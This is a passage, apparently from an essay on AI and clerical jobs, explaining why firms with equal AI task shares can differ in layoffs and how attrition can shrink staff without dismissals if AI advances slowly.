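Every row has the same task share, so all of them would score the same on any measure of coverage or exposure. The last row would look fairly harmless in the firm's payroll, although the three contractors have lost their work. A firm could also keep all ten and give them work it never had time for, such as calling clients about missing documents, if that brings in enough money to pay them.

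The firm in the first row can get down to six clerks in two years without layoffs if two leave each year and it replaces neither. But it can only keep avoiding layoffs if AI advances slowly enough for resignations to keep up. If AI could do 80% of the work after those two years, the firm would need only two of its six clerks, and would have to find other work for the other four or dismiss them. Few workers are quitting at the moment, so firms have less room to shrink this way.
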